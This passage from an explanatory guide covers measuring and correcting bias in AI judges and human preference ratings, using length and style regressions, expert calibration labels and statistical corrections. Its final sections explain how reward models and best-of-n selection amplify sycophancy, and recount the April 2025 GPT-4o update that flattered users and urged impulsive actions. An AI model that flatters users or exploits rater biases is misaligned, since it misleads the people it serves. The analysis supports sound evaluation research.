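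The split also can't distinguish the effect of length from the effects of features that accompany it. If A's longer responses are also warmer, a judge that likes warmth could produce the same table. Splitting the data again by warmth would leave very few disagreements in each group, so researchers usually estimate several effects at once with a regression.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

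The Bradley–Terry model predicts a rater's choice from the difference between two hidden scores. When researchers use it to rank models, each model has one score, and they can add terms for style:

log(p / (1 − p)) = r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance that the rater picks A, and *r* is a model's score. Each *z* is the difference between the two responses in one feature, such as length, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with the rater's choice. Setting every *z* to zero gives the predicted chance that the rater would pick A if both responses had the same style.

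In 2024 the organisation behind Arena applied this to its users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measures length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and divides the difference between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. After a further rescaling to make the features comparable, the coefficients were:

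| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that one extra unit of the rescaled length difference multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28. An answer that would otherwise have an even chance of winning would then win 56% of the time.

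Adding length to the model cut the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, so most of the apparent preference for lists may have been a preference for longer answers. A feature missing from the model could distort the length coefficient in the same way. For example, LMSYS warns that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

The adjustment lowered xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th on the leaderboard and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

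### Style adjustment on public leaderboards

Dubois and colleagues had already used a similar regression for an AI judge in length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 version of an automated chatbot test. They divided the length difference by its standard deviation and applied the tanh function, which limits the influence of extreme values. A difference of two standard deviations becomes 0.96, and a difference of five becomes almost exactly 1.

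Arena still controls for style with extra terms in its Bradley–Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. In *Sentiment Control*, Arena also tried a wider definition of style that includes the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. The data company Scale AI runs a competing leaderboard that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

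These adjustments may need to change when the task or the voting method does. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected search votes differently from chat votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. A developer who studied only the text of the two answers would have missed both biases. Arena added a term for each in May.

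Developers can fit such a model to their own ratings with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a free software package that Arena released under an earlier name.

### When a preference for length is a bias

A leaderboard that adjusts for length removes the whole association between length and votes, including any part that exists because longer answers are more complete. A developer has to compare the raters' preferences with those of experts to find out how much of the association is bias.

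Suppose the judge in the worked example chooses the longer response in 134 of the 200 comparisons (67%), and the experts do so in 104 (52%). The judge's bias towards length is 15 percentage points. If the experts had chosen the longer response 80% of the time, the same judge would have a 13-point bias against length, even though a regression on its verdicts alone would still show that it tended to choose longer responses.

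Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built this comparison into a statistical model called Bridge. It assumes that people's ratings come from a hidden score, and that the judge's score is a rescaled version of it plus the effects of features that the judge weighs differently:

judge's score = β × people's score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

A positive γ means that the judge values a feature more than people do, and a negative γ means that it values the feature less. The researchers estimate these coefficients in three steps:

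1. They find the probability that the judge gives each possible verdict. For OpenAI's models they read the probabilities from the model's output, and for the other judges they collected 50 verdicts on each item and counted them.

2. They convert the probabilities into a single score for each item. With two possible verdicts, the score is the logarithm of the odds.

3. They fit a regression that predicts people's ratings from the judge's score and the features. If a feature improves the prediction, the judge and the people are giving it different weight.

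Maia Polo and colleagues began with 47 features, including word count, sentiment and creativity, and merged those that were closely correlated. They then compared six AI judges with human voters on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. All six judges gave less weight than the voters to length and creativity, and more to bold text. They also gave less weight than people to length on BigGen Bench, a test with about 2,780 rated responses.

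This appears to contradict the premise of length-controlled AlpacaEval, that AI judges overrate long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4 Turbo, the main judge on AlpacaEval. They suggest that the results differ because they compared ratings of individual responses, whereas Dubois and colleagues compared overall results for models.

Neither result shows how the judges compare with experts. Arena's voters favour long answers, so a judge could favour them less than the voters do and still favour them more than an expert would. The sizes of the coefficients are also hard to compare between judges. On the Arena data, GPT-4.1-nano's length coefficient was −2.05 and GPT-4.1's was −0.54, but each is on its judge's own scale, and a judge that gives more extreme probabilities will tend to have coefficients further from zero.

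On technical prompts, the researchers found no significant differences between the judges and the voters. They suspect the two groups diverge mainly on subjective questions, but the technical sample was smaller and could have missed real differences.

### Citations and length in scientific answers

Hou and colleagues' study of citations, published in August 2026, is closer to a comparison with experts because researchers supplied the human ratings. It uses two datasets of AI answers to scientific questions, SciArena and ResearchQA. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons, with votes from 102 researchers. ResearchQA has 169 comparisons, with votes from a pool of 31 annotators who have PhD-level training. The four AI judges were the open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, the last of which its developers had trained specifically to judge responses.

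Hou and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each judge's verdicts and to the researchers' votes. For SciArena, they let the effects of features vary between pairs of models, subjects and types of question, so that a few unusual groups would not determine the result. The figures below are changes in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for each extra standard deviation of a feature:

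| Dataset and feature | Researchers | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena: variety of sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| SciArena: number of citations | −3.5 | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama, no significant effect for the others |
| SciArena: length | −1.2 (not significant) | Strongly positive for Gemma and Qwen, negligible for Skywork |
| ResearchQA: variety of sources | +11.7 | +7.8 for Llama, +8.8 for Gemma, no significant effect for the others |
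| ResearchQA: length | +21.4 | +9.1 for Llama, +11.2 for Gemma, +5.9 for Qwen, no significant effect for Skywork |

Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers in both datasets, but more strongly than the researchers did on SciArena and less strongly on ResearchQA. A developer who subtracted a fixed amount for length on both would therefore make the ResearchQA results worse.

The ResearchQA figures are less certain, partly because the sample is small. The answers also all came from the same two models, and the regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model wrote longer and better answers, some of the 21.4 points could reflect the quality of its answers.

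The ResearchQA annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when their citations did not match the reference list, while the AI judges showed no comparable penalty. Only the annotators could open the cited sources, which may explain some of the difference. Warning the judges about length changed at most 3% of their verdicts.

### Finding features nobody suspected

A regression can test only the features that someone has thought to include. One way to find others is to read the comparisons on which the judge and the experts disagree, along with any reasons the experts recorded. Whoever reads them should also see comparisons on which the judge and the experts agreed, without knowing which are which. For example, if Model A flatters the user in 24 of the 39 comparisons where only the judge chose A, that is much weaker evidence that the judge's bias follows flattery if Model A also does so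 in 46 of the 75 where both chose A, because the two rates are almost the same.

Language models can do this search on a larger scale. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated it as follows:

1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse response in each pair to include a known bias, such as extra length.

2. The judge chooses a response and explains its choice. When it is wrong, it has to explain its reasoning in more depth.

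3. The teacher reads these explanations, names possible new biases and merges any that overlap.

4. The teacher adds each possible bias to the wrong responses in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list, and the process repeats up to four times.

The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including a preference for unusual information. Rewriting responses to add the features the judges favoured raised their error rates by 6.9 points on average. JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, so making a wrong response more attractive does not make it correct unless the rewriting happens to fix the error. The researchers also checked that added length and altered answers did not explain the effect.

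However, accepting a bias whenever the error rate rises is too lenient. If a rewrite has no real effect but some verdicts change at random, the error rate will rise almost half the time. The longest list, with 48 biases, was for a judge that was wrong 48.6% of the time before any rewriting, which is close to guessing, so some of those biases may be noise.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar filter to reward models and identifies six features that may raise their scores without improving the response. It argues that specific descriptions of features are more useful than broad ones such as "length" or "confidence", because a developer can write a controlled edit for a specific description.

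### Features learned from the data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found features without asking a model to guess at biases. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a limited set. Their networks learned 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair.

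OpenAI's GPT-5 read examples with high values of each feature and described what they had in common. A smaller model then used each description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if these labels matched the feature's values. A regression then estimated how each feature affected people's choices, holding length constant.

In an analysis of seven datasets of human feedback, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate on Arena by 31 points, and voters often chose a harmful answer instead. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised the win rate by 7 points.

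A feature's description can also suggest the wrong reason for people's preference. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that people disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to their requests, rather than because they opposed it. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to avoid the topic even when it is relevant.

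In predicting people's choices, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a reward model did. They also matched at least one of the reasons raters gave in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the method can't find a bias about something that never differs between the responses. The researchers also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method would therefore be a poor way to discover that hired raters miss factual errors.

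Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the internal activity of the model that does the rating. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features inside a reward model by whether they rise or fall with human preference. One of these features responds to structured, analytical content such as calculations and code. *SparseRM* (2025) finds that, in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the features most useful for predicting preferences about truthfulness include features for untrue remarks and for disagreement. These methods require access to a model's internal activity, which developers usually don't have for commercial judges.

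As with length, the developer still has to compare each feature's effect on the judge's choices with its effect on the experts'.

### Testing the candidates on new expert labels

A search through many features will usually find some that, by chance, seem to matter. If a developer tests 47 independent features at the usual 5% threshold and none has a real effect, at least one will still look significant 91% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁷).

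The simplest way to correct for testing many features is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 47 features, a result needs a p-value below about 0.001. The length difference in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.0002, so it would pass. Maia Polo and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the features declared significant. It remains valid when features are correlated, such as length and the number of lists.

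The developer needs a separate batch of expert labels for the test, as when tuning a judge's prompt. After searching the first batch, the developer should write down a few candidate features with the expected direction of each effect, and test only those on the second batch. A feature that stood out among many will usually have a smaller effect in the second batch, because it stood out partly by luck.

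Testing fewer features also saves expert time. If the true difference is 27.5 points, a developer who tests only length needs about 115 new comparisons for an 80% chance of confirming it. Testing 47 features with the Bonferroni correction raises that number to about 245. If the true difference is half as large, testing only length requires about 455.

If length passes, the developer can use controlled edits again to test whether length itself is the cause. If padding the responses changes the judge's ratings but not the experts', length is at least part of the problem. If padding changes neither, the judge is more likely to be responding to something that usually comes with length, such as warmth or extra detail.

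## Correcting an average score with a few expert labels

Suppose the developer runs the judge on 1,800 more comparisons of models A and B, drawn at random from the same source as the 200 that experts rated. The judge prefers A in 58% of them, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 60%. The interval excludes 50%, but the whole lead could still be bias, because the judge preferred A nine percentage points more often than the experts did on those 200.

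Several statistical methods use the 200 labels to estimate how often experts would have preferred A. They correct only the average and can't show which of the 1,800 verdicts are wrong.

A judge that agrees closely with people still needs this correction. In Arawjo's simulations of graded scores, for many measures of agreement, uncorrected ratings were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect".

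### Four estimates of Model A's win rate

The simplest estimate ignores the judge and uses the experts' 48%, whose 95% interval extends 7 points either side.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, takes the judge's win rate on the new comparisons and subtracts the net bias measured on the labelled ones:

estimate = 58% − 9 points = 49%

The 58% has a standard error of 1.2 points and the nine-point bias has one of 3.8, which combine to √(1.2² + 3.8²), or 4.0 points. The resulting interval extends 8 points either side, slightly more than the interval from the experts alone. The judge disagrees with the experts so often that its bias is harder to measure than the win rate itself.

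The tuned form, known as PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less weight. It starts from the experts' 48% and adds only part of the change in the judge's win rate between the labelled and the new comparisons:

estimate = experts' win rate + weight × (judge's new win rate − judge's old win rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight that makes the interval narrowest. It is the covariance between the judge's and the experts' choices, divided by the product of the variance of the judge's choices and 1 plus the ratio of labelled to unlabelled items. The judge and the experts both chose A in 37.5% of the labelled comparisons. If their choices were unrelated, both would be expected to choose A in 0.57 × 0.48, or 27.4%, of them. The covariance is the difference, 0.101. The variance of the judge's choices is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245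 and the ratio of labelled to unlabelled items is 0.11, so the weight is 0.101 / (0.245 × 1.11), or 0.37. The corrected estimate is 48% + 0.37 × 1 point, or 48.4%.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978, was designed for medical screening tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity to work backwards from the judge's win rate to the true one:

estimate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / J = (0.58 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.406 = 50.5%

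Dividing by Youden's J, which is 0.406 here, multiplies any error in the numerator by about 2.5. When the errors in sensitivity and specificity are included, the interval extends 16 points on either side of the estimate.

All four estimates fit the formula for the tuned method, with different weights:

| Method | Weight on the change in the judge's win rate | Estimate of A's win rate | 95% interval |
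|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 48.0% | 41% to 55% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 49.0% | 41% to 57% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.37 | 48.4% | 42% to 55% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1 / J = 2.46 | 50.5% | 34% to 67% |

A's apparent lead has disappeared. None of the estimates shows that B is better either, because every interval includes 50%.

The judge's 1,800 extra ratings also added very little. The squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' choices is 0.101² / (0.245 × 0.250), or about 0.17. The tuned method reduces the variance by 0.9 times this, or about 15%, where 0.9 is the share of comparisons without expert labels. With the judge, the 200 expert labels therefore give about the same precision as 200 / 0.85, or 236, would alone. The extra 36 labels would cost $576 at the earlier price of $16 for two expert ratings of an item, so the judge is worth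 using if it costs less than about 30 cents a comparison.

Arawjo advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with people is below 0.2, and considers a judge worthwhile if the figure is at least 0.4. At 0.4, each expert label is worth roughly one and a half labels used without the judge. The judge in the example has a squared correlation below 0.2, even though it agrees with experts 70% of the time.

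### Why raw scores are too high for weak models

The nine-point bias depends on how good Model A really is, as well as on the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones.

A judge has more chances to mistake a bad response for a good one when the model is weak, and more chances to make the opposite mistake when the model is strong. The judge in the example would choose A in 37.5% of comparisons even if A never deserved to win, and in only 78% if A always did. A true win rate of 20% would therefore appear as 46%, and one of 90% as 74%.

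The two kinds of error cancel at one particular win rate:

break-even point = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For this judge, the raw score is correct when the true score is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.219), or 63%. The raw score is too high when the true score is below 63% and too low when it is above.

### Which correction to use

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the share of good responses changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose A's true win rate is 48% in the labelled comparisons but 70% in the new ones. The judge would then report 66%:

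- Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old nine-point bias and gives 57%, although the judge now understates A's win rate by four points.
- The tuned method gives 51%, because it puts most of its weight on the old expert labels.
- Rogan–Gladen gives 70%, apart from sampling error.

Chen and colleagues recommend the opposite when the calibration set is a random sample of the items to be scored. They prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is then always more precise than Rogan–Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. The tuned form is even more precise, and no other method in the broad class they consider improves on it.

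They also tested the methods on Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and the researchers used 10% of them for calibration. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the untuned form and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen's intervals were so wide because it divides by J, which was only 0.14 to 0.46 for the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2.

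By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given 90% intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. With so few labels and such poor judges, even the best correction seems to have been no better than ignoring the judge, so these results give little reason to use either one. The uncorrected scores were much worse. For some combinations of judge and models, their 90% intervals never contained the true win rate.

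The two papers are mathematically compatible but differ on which assumption a developer can rely on. If experts label a random sample of the comparisons the developer wants to score, the tuned method is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is for a developer who has to use old labels to correct scores on new data, but it works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both. That is doubtful for preference ratings. A's win rate usually changes because someone has changed the model, and the new version may write longer or warmer responses that also affect the judge's error rates.

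When errors depend on a known feature such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy of correcting each group separately and then averaging the results. In the worked example, the judge's bias towards A grows when A writes the longer response more often. Correcting by group would account for that change, but subtracting a fixed nine points would not.

Some leaderboards use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, but most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the sampling plan does not depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings from such leaderboards.

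For graded scores, a single weight may be too crude. A judge's 4 might correspond to an average expert score of 3.8, while its 5 corresponds to only 4.0. Chen and colleagues recommend replacing each judge score with the estimated average expert score for items the judge scored that way. The method then adds the average remaining error on the labelled items. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than the tuned method when the relationship between judge and expert scores was curved.

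### Splitting calibration labels between good and bad responses

Rogan–Gladen needs separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity comes only from responses that experts consider good, and specificity only from those they consider bad. Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two. If *y* is the share of responses that the judge marks as good, then approximately:

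bad responses / good responses = (1/y − 1) × √(judge's error rate on bad responses / its error rate on good ones)

The developer should therefore collect more labels for whichever kind of response is more common and whichever kind the judge gets wrong more often. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30% of bad responses, wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and marks half of all responses as good. The formula divides 200 labels into 127 bad responses and 73 good ones. With unlimited judge ratings, this split would give a 95% interval of ±9.6 points, compared with ±10.5 for an equal split. The formula assumes that the judge makes few errors, so it is only approximate here. The best split under the full variance formula is 151 bad responses and 49 good ones, but this would narrow the interval only slightly more, to ±9.4 points.

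The error rates are unknown at the start, so Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. In the worked example, the formula gives almost equal numbers of the two kinds, which a random sample already provides.

The split is hard to carry out because nobody knows whether a response is good until an expert has rated it. A developer could use older labelled items or create bad responses by planting errors, but the judge may find planted errors easier or harder to spot than real ones. Choosing items by the judge's verdict is worse, because if experts see mostly responses that the judge has passed, its sensitivity will look too high and its specificity too low, unless the developer weights the items to account for their chance of selection. A deliberately unbalanced sample needs the same weighting before the developer can use it for prediction-powered inference.

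### Reusing one calibration set for two models

Labelling responses from every new model is expensive, so developers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. In the running example, that would mean applying the same 200 labels to the next version of Model A. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic exam for AI models with known answers. The two models were Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

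| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set per model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned method, one set per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Tuned method, one set per model, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

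In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's raw scores put it well behind. The shared correction more than doubled that error, and the true gap fell far outside its interval.

This happened because of the division by J. When two models share the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one Rogan–Gladen estimate from the other leaves:

corrected gap = raw gap / J

A shared correction therefore always enlarges the raw gap, and it cannot reverse the gap as long as J is positive. If the judge has put two models in the wrong order, the correction makes that order look more certain. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers, and dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives the −33 in the table. On Gemma's answers J was 0.09, so the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and the shared error rates did not apply.

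Separate calibration removed the confident error, but Rogan–Gladen's interval then covered almost every plausible result. The tuned method identified the right winner but overstated the gap by about ten points. Fiedler repeated the test with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, and three of the tuned method's four biology intervals excluded the true gap. With judges this poor, the tuned method relies mainly on the labelled questions, so an unlucky sample of them may explain the overstatement.

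Fiedler recommends several checks before anyone relies on a corrected score:

- Report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals for each model. In the worked example, J is 0.41 with an interval from about 0.28 to 0.53, which is too uncertain for Rogan–Gladen to be much use.
- When comparing models, report the difference between their J values with its interval. In biology the difference was −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13), a clear warning against sharing labels.
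- State which correction was used, how many labels it had, and whether the models shared them.
- State which sources of uncertainty the interval covers, and keep items paired when both models answered the same questions.
- Make a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models, instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

A shared correction can mislead even when it passes the second check. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to +0.02), yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Checking J for each model also requires labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

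### How many expert labels a judge can save

Corrections are most useful for new models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an example of how badly an uncorrected judge can fail with such models. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its answers as the key. Models X and Y both get those 80 right. X also gets 10 of the other 20 right and Y gets 15, so their true scores are 90 and 95. When a model and the judge are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, their answers match and the model earns a point. X therefore scores 90 against the judge's key and Y only 85.

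Dorner and colleagues then prove two limits on what a correction can achieve. One is that, however many ratings the judge provides, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the expert labels by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.17 and the limit is 1.20, so the 200 expert labels can be made worth at most about 240.

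They also show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. The limit is then 2, so using the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. The judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones, so it is also right 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead missed 50 of the wrong answers and rejected 50 correct ones, its accuracy would be the same, but each expert label would be worth at most 1.25.

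The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Verdicts have two values, such as right and wrong. When the judge gives a probability instead, the factor of two still applies to prediction-powered inference under a similar condition.
- The expert labels come from a simple random sample. Sampling each group of items separately may do somewhat better, but in the researchers' tests it rarely saved more than half the labels.
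- The method is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box.
- For the factor of two, the judge must be right at least half the time but no more often than the model.

The last condition suits questions with right answers, where judging a response is about as hard as producing one. It is less informative for preference ratings, because a 48% win rate against a strong rival doesn't mean a model is weak. The judge in the worked example agrees with experts 70% of the time, well above A's 48%, so the factor-of-two limit does not formally apply. The judge's low correlation with the experts limits the saving much more severely than that.

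Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than answering, for example when the judge only has to check whether a response states a medicine's dose. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of 2 to 4. But in tests with models from 2024, savings above a factor of 2 were rare. With GPT-4 as the judge, savings stayed below 2 for all six models on MT-Bench. On MMLU, an older academic exam, savings with judges that gave a plain verdict exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

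With the wrong correction, a calibrated judge can give a less precise estimate than expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a narrower interval than estimating the win rate directly from the same number of expert labels. At a true win rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes qualified, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 were closer. GPT-4.1-mini qualified on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for the judge.

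### Limiting the judge's error rates

Another approach is to estimate the win rate, sensitivity and specificity together by choosing the values that make all the observed counts most likely. Chen and colleagues show that, for two-valued ratings, this is as precise as the tuned method in large samples. With few labels, however, the estimated error rates can be implausible.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the error rates to a range based on the labelled items. For the worked example, its default range would keep the judge's sensitivity between about 0.73 and 0.82 and its specificity between about 0.57 and 0.68. Narrow ranges reduce variance but introduce bias if the true rates lie outside them.

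In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, this method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9%, similar to the effect of having 10% more expert labels. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and applying the method within each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method uses the same labels to set the ranges and to estimate the score, and the researchers' proofs do not cover this reuse.

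Their formulas also show that knowing the judge's exact error rates would make the 200 expert labels in the worked example as informative as about 500. But if the developer assumed a sensitivity five points too high, A's estimated win rate would be about 3.6 points too low, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove the error.

### Learning from models that experts have already rated

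A developer with complete expert labels for several older models can use them to predict a new model's score. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Consensus* with feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the programs and then judged one another's feedback. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them.

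Most judges approved at least 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so this leniency barely affected the judges' overall accuracy. But a majority vote of all 14 judges misjudged one model's share of valid comments by 14.8 points. Repairing missing and badly formatted verdicts cut the largest error to 4.8 points, and rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected cut it to 2.8.

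The researchers then fitted a regression to the share of each model's feedback that each judge approved. The regression uses the same equation as Rogan–Gladen but estimates every model's true score and every judge's error rates together. The human labels keep those estimates close to the known values. To score a new model, the developer has the existing judges rate its feedback and refits the regression.

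Without human labels for any model, the largest error was 15.8 points, so agreement among the judges could not replace human labels. Labels for one model were enough to match the best voting rule. With labels for five models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because four of the six models scored between 92.8% and 93.5%. Predicting each model's score as the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. A developer who uses the regression should still have experts label a random sample of the new model's responses, especially if the new model is much better than the old ones or writes in a different style.

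## When biased ratings are used to train a model

A reward model learns from every individual label, so correcting the average rating still leaves the wrong labels in its training data. Lowering all the model's scores by a fixed amount would not help, because the same responses would still rank highest.

Training also enlarges the error. A test only scores the responses a model writes, but training makes the highest-scoring responses more common, and raters are especially likely to have overrated those.

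### How selection enlarges a modest bias

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose half of a model's responses are long and half are short, and quality in both groups runs evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model has learned the raters' liking for length, so it scores a short response at its true quality and a long one at its quality plus 0.1. Given one of each, it prefers the long one 59.5% of the time, while experts would do so 50% of the time. The share of long responses among those the developer keeps is:

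share = 1 − (0.95ⁿ + 0.05ⁿ) / 2

| Responses to choose from (*n*) | Share of kept responses that are long | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 78% | 0.93 |
| 64 | 98% | 0.97 |

One in ten long responses scores above 1, which no short response can do. A set of 64 candidates has a 96% chance of including at least one of these high-scoring long responses, in which case the developer always keeps a long response. Quality still rises because length does no harm in this example. If the bonus went to a fault instead, such as endorsing a view of the sister that nobody can check, 98% of the kept responses would have that fault.

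Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Let *g* be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if not, and let *U* be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than this one. Then:

change in the feature's frequency = n × covariance of g and Uⁿ⁻¹

When *n* is large, Uⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero for all but the top responses, so the result depends on how common the feature is among them. Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule, with optimisation strength in place of *n*.

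The type of response that raters choose more often can still receive a lower average reward. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits the log-odds of the raters' choices, so a few lopsided results can outweigh many close ones. Suppose each pair contains one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and 2% of the time in the tenth. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the reward model scores correcting responses higher on average.

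Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-*n* made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so an average over all the questions could hide the increase.

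### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

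Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of customers who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it sided with the customers. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

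OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even if that meant relying on testers' impressions over good A/B results. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

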